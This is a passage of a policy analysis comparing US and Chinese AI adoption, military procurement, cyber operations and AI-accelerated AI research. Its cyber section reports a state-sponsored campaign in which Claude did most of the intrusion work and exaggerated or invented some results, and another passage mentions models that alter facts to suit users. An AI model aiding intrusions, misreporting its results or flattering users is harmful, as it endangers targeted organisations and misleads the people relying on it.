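Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On that broader measure, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

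Large companies use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that an average of 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. The bureau's next figures may not be comparable, because an executive order has made it replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions.

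*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms were using AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. That is far higher than the Census Bureau's figure, but the Bureau gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank and covers only two weeks, so the two surveys can both be right.

The Chinese figure of 30% is higher than the American average for all businesses and lower than the average for large ones, but neither comparison is fair because the Chinese figure covers only manufacturers above a certain size. These figures therefore can't confirm the claim in ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a reprinted opinion article, that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than China.

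A survey published in 2024 by the American software company SAS allows a better comparison because it asked the same question in both countries. Among the 1,600 business decision-makers surveyed worldwide, 83% of those in China said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States. But 24% of the American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese ones. The survey is old and SAS sells this kind of software, but the result fits the smart-factory counts and Ding's warning that Chinese firms may adopt a technology without making full use of it.

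Widespread use of AI has so far done little for productivity, at least in countries with good surveys. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms in the past three years. More than two-thirds of them used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey last winter reported no effect on employment. These answers mostly predate the strongest agents of 2026, which can take on much longer tasks.

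The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years. If they are right, and Chinese firms gain twice as much, China's relative gain from better deployment would be about 1.4% over three years. That would be useful but smaller than a normal year's productivity growth in China. A much larger effect would require AI to change what firms do, which no survey yet shows in either country. China has no comparable survey, only examples chosen by officials, such as a 40% cut in the time some drug developers need for early research.

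### Tokens

China also publishes a national count of tokens processed. The daily count rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Jiang's *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts the June figure at more than 500 trillion, which would mean use more than tripled in three months.

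That figure is hard to reconcile with the forecast of 100 quadrillion tokens for all of 2026 in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026). At 500 trillion a day, China would process 92 quadrillion in the second half of the year, leaving 8 quadrillion for the first half, or only about two months of use at the March rate. Either the forecast is too low or the two figures count different things.

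The United States has no national count of tokens processed. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 42 trillion a day. China's official national count was 30 trillion a day in June 2025. One American company was therefore processing tokens on a scale similar to all of China, though many of its users live outside the United States.

Tokens are a poor measure of work. TechNode explains that agents repeatedly look things up, reread their material and check the results of their actions, and each repetition uses more tokens. Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model drew 68 times as many token calls as Hunyuan 2 in its first week, but its customers are very unlikely to have done 68 times as much work.

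### Shortages and higher prices

Chinese demand has grown much faster than the supply of chips. From June 2025 to June 2026, the official token count rose about 17-fold, while the country's AI computing capacity nearly tripled, rising by 177%, according to 王. Each unit of capacity was therefore handling about six times as many tokens. Models that need less computing power and better software explain part of this. Rented foreign chips, a change in counting method and the use of previously idle machines may also have contributed.

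Idle data centres were a problem in China in early 2025. JPMorganChase cites an estimate from that March that up to 80% of them might be unused, after a building boom with little regard for demand. By June 2026 the industry ministry put utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%. That figure includes ordinary computing, so it doesn't show how busy the AI chips are, but developers' behaviour suggests they have few to spare. Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by about 30% in February 2026, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July because Kimi K3 had used up its capacity.

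Fang Lei, who runs the Chinese computing company DataCanvas, told Xinhua that the cost of a token had fallen sharply in a year and could fall to a thousandth of its current level within three years. Developers can raise prices even as token costs fall, because customers move to bigger models and let agents run for hours. The most capable Chinese models also may not be cheaper than their American rivals. In one set of tests, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. If the follower's model in the original example cost half as much per task as the leader's, instead of a quarter, the follower would complete only 0.58 times as many tasks as the leader.

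The follower also loses its lead in the example if it keeps its cheap model but has only a twelfth of the leader's chips, the ratio that Rhodium Group thinks strict export controls could produce by 2027. Wide deployment can therefore make up for a shortage of chips only while the follower's model stays much cheaper than the leader's and remains good enough.

### Chinese models abroad

Many developers outside China have adopted Chinese open-weight models. Chan told Congress that these models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Luong counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen published there by March 2026. China's industry ministry claims 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. That is more than one per person on Earth, so many must be repeated or automatic.

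Chinese models also lead on OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many different models. According to Xinhua, by late July they had processed more tokens there than American models for 13 weeks in a row, and the five most used models were all Chinese. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models easily. Its figures don't include people who use ChatGPT, or companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

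Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for Chinese models in code, research papers and patents. American and Chinese developers adopted the models at similar rates just after release, but growth levelled off sooner among Americans. Researchers in the two countries mentioned them about equally often. Chinese models almost never appear in American patents, although ChatGPT, Claude and Llama often do.

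Jin and colleagues suspect that patents understate the use of Chinese models because lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming them. Timing may also contribute, because the patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing and Chinese models became popular only recently.

Chan points out that American companies still earn far more from their models because they charge for access. When a bank in Brazil downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, Alibaba gets no payment. Alibaba may gain a cloud customer later, and JPMorganChase notes that Chinese companies can offer their models through the networks and data centres they have built across Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. American developers can spend their revenue on chips straight away. A country's companies can therefore have a large share of the world's downloads but only a small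 share of the revenue that funds the next model.

### Whether China is ahead

Good evidence shows that China leads in factory robots and in supplying open-weight models to the world's developers. China also has the most users of generative AI, about twice the US population, though with 1.4 billion people it would lead even with modest adoption. The United States leads in paid use and probably in self-driving cars. It is unclear which country has the larger share of people or firms using AI, or which gets more output from it.

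China's position in AI deployment is weaker than talk of a Chinese lead implies. Its clearest lead, in industrial robots, began long before AI Plus and has little to do with language models. The robot lead does show that Chinese manufacturers can adopt complicated technology quickly when it is profitable, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Ding's figures. If AI for factories becomes as reliable as a welding robot, China is better placed than any other country to install it. For office work, software and research, where language models are most useful today, nobody has shown that Chinese organisations get more out of AI than American ones.

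## Military and intelligence use

A Chinese army unit can download DeepSeek's newest open-weight model on the day it comes out, but much more work is needed before the unit can rely on it in a war. Officials have to write a contract and install the model on a network disconnected from the internet. Engineers have to connect it to military data, which often sit in old and incompatible software. Testers need to learn how it fails when an enemy jams radios or plants false information, and commanders need rules on when to trust it. The force also needs enough drones, ships and headquarters with hardware that can run it. American forces have to take the same steps, so a US lead of several months can disappear while officials are still approving the better model.

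The earlier formula for the usable lag also applies to military use if each side's release delay is replaced by the time it takes to field a finished model. Suppose the follower's developers are 6 months behind, and its armed forces take 12 months to field a model while the leader's take 20. The usable lag is then 6 + 12 − 20 = −2 months, which means the follower's forces get the capability two months before the leader's.

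Anthropic argues that a government could field a new capability in targeting, hacking or swarm coordination in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, which needs little more than computers and skilled people, but a drone swarm also needs drones, radios and trained crews. President Trump has acknowledged that the American military is slow even to get access to models. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told agencies to close the gap between the AI models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

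### Which tasks need the newest model

A model a few months old is usually enough for translating documents or tracking spare parts, because these tasks don't get harder when the enemy gets a better model. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) expects the first military uses to be slower, analytical jobs before and after combat, such as combining intelligence reports, listing targets and assessing damage. Remler judged the Chinese models of early 2026 good enough for some of this work but immature for wider use.

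A small drone can't carry a frontier model because the chips would use too much power, and a link to a distant data centre is too slow and too easy to jam. Engineers therefore train small models for particular jobs. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, less than a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's size. Researchers at a Chinese military university shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and keep navigating after losing contact, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). For such work, good sensors and many drones probably matter more than the newest language model.

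The newest model matters most when one side has to find something the other has missed. Suppose both sides use a program with 100 security flaws. The leader's model can find 80 of them, and the follower's can find 60 of those 80. If both sides repair every flaw they find, the follower has no way into the leader's systems, while the leader still knows 20 ways into the follower's. Even here, the leader gets the full benefit only if its engineers install the repairs. If they repaired only half of the flaws their model found, the follower could still use about 30 of its 60.

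Those repairs can come quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. The newest models probably also matter for weapons research, since running more copies of an older model may not help with a problem it can't solve. Governments keep most of that work secret, so there is little public evidence either way.

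### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its smaller orders, partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of those for command, intelligence and similar systems had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

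More recent requests name commercial models. The examples below come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news report on an investigation by two U.S. House committees.

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI for a military office network | Z.ai's GLM |
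| March 2025 | A training range for cyber operations | DeepSeek and others |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path and image analysis | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on an isolated network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

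A tender shows what a unit wanted, but not whether a supplier delivered a working system or whether soldiers use it. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well any of these systems performed. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but Recorded Future (2025) thinks the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work.

The number of tenders naming DeepSeek is uncertain. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents naming it in six months, while Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so either figure is a tiny share of the total. The PLA displayed drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, according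 to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, but the display didn't show how much these machines can do without a human operator.

China's policy of military-civil fusion, a national priority since 2017, aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military technology. Remler says practical friction slows it, but no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Communist Party. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA still led. Of the 1,560 organisations that won a contract, nearly four-fifths won only one. The policy has therefore brought in many new suppliers, but most have done little business with the PLA so far.

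### Chips, skill and trust

The PLA needs few chips for experiments like these. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on two H100s. Sixteen H100s provide less than 0.001% of the AI computing power inside China, and export controls are unlikely to stop a determined buyer from getting so few.

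McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless argue that export controls limit the PLA, because it uses commercial models and the controls slow the companies that make them. They also found hundreds of PLA requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, but Nvidia would gain from looser controls. Many of the requests do require Chinese technology, and Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A chip shortage would matter much more if the PLA wanted to give large models to hundreds of thousands of staff.

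PLA researchers also use American models to train their own systems. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one case, a military intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so even an old model was useful for this.

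Some PLA writing on AI is unreliable. Cheung and Lau describe experts at an army academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and prefer the "more compact" V3, but both models have 671 billion parameters. The experts' more serious complaint was that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

Chinese leaders also doubt their own officers, and Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the PLA wants AI to help with decisions. By January 2026, five of the six men Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, including the last two with substantial operational experience. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to the same distrust.

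Officially, the PLA insists that commanders stay in charge. Lim counted articles in its newspaper that gave a human the final say over AI and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold rise, compared with a somewhat slower 2.6-fold rise in articles about AI. The newspaper prints approved policy, so the counts don't show what officers believe. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper also warned of AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. Such models are a particular danger for an army that has lost its most experienced commanders, because their replacements may be less able to recognise bad advice.

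### The Pentagon and its suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website for using commercial AI models that about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors have access to. The first model offered was Google's Gemini, for unclassified work.

The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over the terms for using Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may conduct. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products,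 and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

American forces had meanwhile come to depend on Claude for real operations. According to Remler, Claude reportedly helped select targets in Iran in 2026, when the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is stronger evidence of military use than any of the Chinese tenders, although nobody has published a measure of how much Claude contributed.

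Trump signed the national security memorandum on June 5. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Trump gave them 120 days to change their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers, and 90 days to plan for more secure computing power. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush would leave Americans exposed.

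Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but its staff have to test and connect each model separately. A PLA unit that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it even if its supplier withdraws.

### Cyber operations

Hacking is the clearest case of a trailing state using AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check them.

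The hackers in this campaign used an American model, so China's lag in building models didn't hinder them, but Anthropic could detect them. Using a Chinese model on Chinese servers avoids that problem, and such models have improved quickly. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

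The House committees, whose Republican chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits alone don't show that the unit uses Z.ai's models in its operations.

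Hackers can also make up for a weaker model with more attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that a full AI attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65, although no public model completed the attack at the time. If a later model succeeded in 1% of attempts at the same price, £100,000 would pay for about 1,500 attempts, of which about 15 would succeed. Defenders still have some advantages. The centre found AI attacks fairly easy to detect, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the known campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software.

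### Whether a lead of months could decide a war

Anthropic argues that a lead matters by imagining that a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first. The Chinese government could then have used it to break into critical American infrastructure before defenders had anything similar. Hackers may stay in a network for years after they get in, so the benefit could outlast the lead.

To decide a war, a cyberattack would have to disable forces that the enemy couldn't repair or replace in time. It would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation, and no attacker could safely test in advance whether it would. A state with a few months' lead in hacking could do great damage without meeting either condition.

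In a longer war, numbers can outweigh quality. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that when two forces shoot at each other directly, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If AI makes the leader's drones 50% more effective, the follower can match them with 22% more drones, because 1.22² is about 1.5.

The result also depends on how widely each side deploys its models. Suppose the leader's model doubles a drone's effectiveness but is on only 10% of its drones, while the follower's older model adds 50% and is on 60% of its drones. Average effectiveness rises by 10% for the leader and 30% for the follower, so with equal numbers of drones, the follower is about 18% stronger. Real battles also depend heavily on surprise, supplies and terrain, which Lanchester's formula leaves out.

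The two sides of this argument partly agree. Probasco and colleagues say that having the best models doesn't mean the American military will be better at deploying AI, and Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could outweigh weaker models. Remler objects to focusing on the gap between American and Chinese models, because a Chinese model that can attack American infrastructure is dangerous even if the United States has a better one.

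A lead of four to eight months probably matters most in hacking, during the weeks or months before defenders install patches. It matters much less for ships, aircraft and large drone fleets, which take years to build, unless AI progress becomes so fast that a few months' lead gives a much larger advantage. But even where adoption and numbers matter more than a lead in AI, China doesn't automatically have the advantage. The United States has reportedly used a frontier model in combat, while the public evidence of the PLA's use of AI consists mostly of tenders, research papers and prototypes.

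## Whether AI-run research widens or closes the gap

A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI did most of the work of improving AI. Researchers already use models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, which helps them build a better model sooner. That model then speeds up the next round. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and Rhodium Group describes it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. At the other end, a model would build its own successor without human help, which no model can do yet.

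### A lead in months and a lead in capability

If research on both sides becomes five times faster and the follower stays six months behind, those six months cover what used to be 30 months of progress. The follower's best model would then be much weaker than the leader's.

The calendar lag can also shrink or grow, depending on when the follower gets the same speed-up. Suppose it is six months behind when AI doubles the leader's speed. A year later, the two would stand like this:

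| When the follower's speed also doubles | Gap, in months of progress at the old speed | Lag on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 6 | 3 months |
| Six months later, when its own models are good enough | 12 | 6 months |
| Not within the year | 18 | 9 months |

In the top row, the calendar lag has halved although the follower is as far behind in capability as before. This could happen if Chinese developers did their research with American models, which Anthropic accuses them of doing already. The middle row describes a follower that has to wait for its own models to improve. The bottom row describes a follower that has good enough models but too few chips to get much research out of them.

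### Why chips limit the speed-up

*AI 2027* uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider about half of all AI progress, and it accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

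That waiting is why the AI Futures Project estimated that a thousand times as many top researchers, with no more chips, would speed up progress only 25 times. Other analysts use a simpler formula, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes people and AI, and compute means the chips available for experiments. With compute fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour gives 1,000^0.55, or about 45 times the speed, which is higher than 25 but still far below 1,000. All these figures are estimates, because nobody has ever had a thousand times as many good researchers.

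The formula also suggests that AI-run research could make a shortage of chips more damaging. Suppose a follower has as many equally good human researchers as the leader but a sixth of the chips for experiments. It improves its methods at (1/6)^0.45, or 45%, of the leader's speed. If AI does all the research, the labour needs chips too, and a follower with a sixth of the chips for both purposes improves its methods at only a sixth of the leader's speed. China's large supply of talented engineers would then matter much less than it does now. This calculation leaves out the large amount that the follower can learn from the leader.

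### How much AI speeds up research today

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study, estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's data on models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

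The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not hold for messier work. METR also had to publish its conclusions without most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted anything that might help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check one of the study's most important findings, that nothing obvious will stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

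*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it has multiplied research labour by about ten. Progress comes from both chips and methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Methods depend on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast through labour alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten.

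Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are weak evidence. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

More chips may explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company also uses compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If Tadepalli is right, a Chinese developer with equally good models but no spare chips would speed up by much less than Anthropic's doubling.

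OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day a human researcher worked. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such measures of activity would suggest.

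The company's November figures show that these abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. People still choose which ideas to pursue.

Both companies are American, and there is no comparable study of a Chinese developer. But judging by the measured lags, Chinese developers now have models about as good as those American researchers were using in the spring or early summer of 2026, so they can probably already get some of the same help from AI, as far as their chips allow.

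### What helps the follower keep up

Research secrets leak even without spies. The AI Futures Project points out that developers learn about a rival's model by reading its documentation or talking to it. The group also expects many researchers would quit if a company isolated them on a guarded site without phones.

Today's agents may also be better suited to following than to leading. They are good at well-defined tasks, and reproducing a known result is much better defined than deciding what to try next. A Chinese developer that reads about a new training method can have agents write the code and test variations. The American company that discovered the method had to pick a promising idea from many bad ones, which still takes experienced people.

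Strong open-weight models make AI help with research available to anyone with the chips to run them. A Chinese laboratory that uses Kimi for its research doesn't need an account with Anthropic, and no American official can cut off its access. Stolen American weights would help in the same way as long as they stayed ahead of the open models.

Diminishing returns could eventually help the follower most. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that better methods would halve the cost of training a given model once a year for another five to ten years before reaching a limit. If AI made research 100 times faster, the leader would reach that limit in 18 to 37 days. It would then have to wait for more chips, and the follower would close the gap in methods when it reached the same limit some months later.

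But by then the leader would have had a far better model for several months. How much that matters depends on what the leader could do with it in that time. If the leader could only sell better software, the follower would lose some customers. If it could break into any network or design much better chips, it might gain an advantage that lasted long after its methods had stopped improving.

### A limited window or ordinary progress

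According to Rhodium Group, this question underlies the Washington dispute over chips in late 2026. Anthropic and many people who want tighter technology controls expect AI to take over AI research within months and think the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and several influential technology investors and executives instead regard AI-run research as another step in normal development and favour keeping China dependent on American chips.

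METR's finding is evidence that something unusual is happening, but a doubling of speed at one company doesn't show that the leader will permanently widen its lead. The argument for a window also has to assume that the follower can't get a similar speed-up soon afterwards.

In May 2026 Anthropic claimed that the United States could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in its chip controls and stopping distillation. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China doesn't match new American models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the advantage of having more chips to grow as models do more of the research.

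If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the earlier formula implies that a 12-month lead requires 12 times the follower's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 144 times (12²). The 11-fold chip advantage that Anthropic cites for strict controls is nearly enough for a 12-month lead. For a 24-month lead, American methods would also have to be 13 times as efficient as Chinese ones, which is more than two years of progress at the usual threefold a year. Chinese developers would have to fail to steal, distil or rediscover most of those methods.

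Faster research on both sides makes a long lead even harder to keep. If effective compute grew 144-fold a year instead of twelvefold, a 144-fold advantage would amount to a lead of 12 months instead of 24. A 24-month lead is therefore plausible only if AI speeds up American research much more than Chinese research, which strict chip controls might achieve.

The record so far doesn't suggest that AI-run research is widening the gap. Chinese developers stayed four to eight months behind in 2026 while American research was accelerating. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic would reply that Chinese developers kept up through rented chips and distillation, and that the controls of November 2026 haven't had time to work.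 Both points are fair, but they support a lead of about one year better than a lead of two years.

### What a slowdown would cost the leader

Amodei does not want to use the whole lead to go faster. In the November essay, he proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones.

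Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

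The AI Futures Project modelled these measures, and Lifland reports the median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can train a better model when it ends. A waiting period, however, interrupts the feedback because researchers have to keep using the older model. These estimates are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

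If American companies alone had to wait, they would lose part of their lead. A Chinese developer that would otherwise have been four to eight months behind would automate its research two to six months after the Americans. By the time AI could do nearly all office work, that developer might be between four and a half months behind and one month ahead. The Americans would probably lose less than this, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have to wait longer for new ones.

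If fully automated AI research is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too, and export controls are the most direct way to slow China down. This is why Rhodium Group connects Amodei's proposals to the dispute over chips. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Amodei also backs three bills: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

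By the earlier formula, strict enforcement of the chip controls adds about three months to China's lag, while the longer waiting period sets the United States back two to five months. Controls could therefore offset most of a short slowdown, but not one that lasted years.

### The case for an agreement

Lifland doubts that anyone will work out how to control far more capable systems within a year or two. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his proposal, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argues that authoritarian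 states must not build the most powerful systems first.

An agreement would need a limit that inspectors could check. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research to rules based on how capable a model is, and Tadepalli's analysis also supports limiting research compute. Halving the chips available for experiments would slow the improvement of methods by about 27%, according to the formula for research progress. If the cap also halved the number of AI researchers a company could run, methods would improve half as fast.

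Chips are easier to count than ideas, but neither government could be confident of the other's total today. ChinaTalk's highest estimate for smuggled chips alone is seven times its lowest. If China hid 90,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of its domestic stock, and ran them at half speed, it could complete a training run 50 times the size of GPT-4's in under nine months. Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing, because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day. A useful agreement would therefore need access to data centres in both countries, which companies and security agencies there have strong reasons to refuse.

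The two governments have so far taken only small steps, none of which limits what either country may build. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

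Supporters of an agreement disagree about what should come first. Anthropic argues that talks with China will go best when the United States has a large lead. But China may see tighter controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and the United States may lose interest in a deal as its lead grows. The risk in Lifland's approach is that China could use an American pause to catch up while pretending to negotiate. With a lead of four to eight months, the United States could risk a pause of a month or two to find out whether China would accept inspections, but it couldn't safely pause for years without them.
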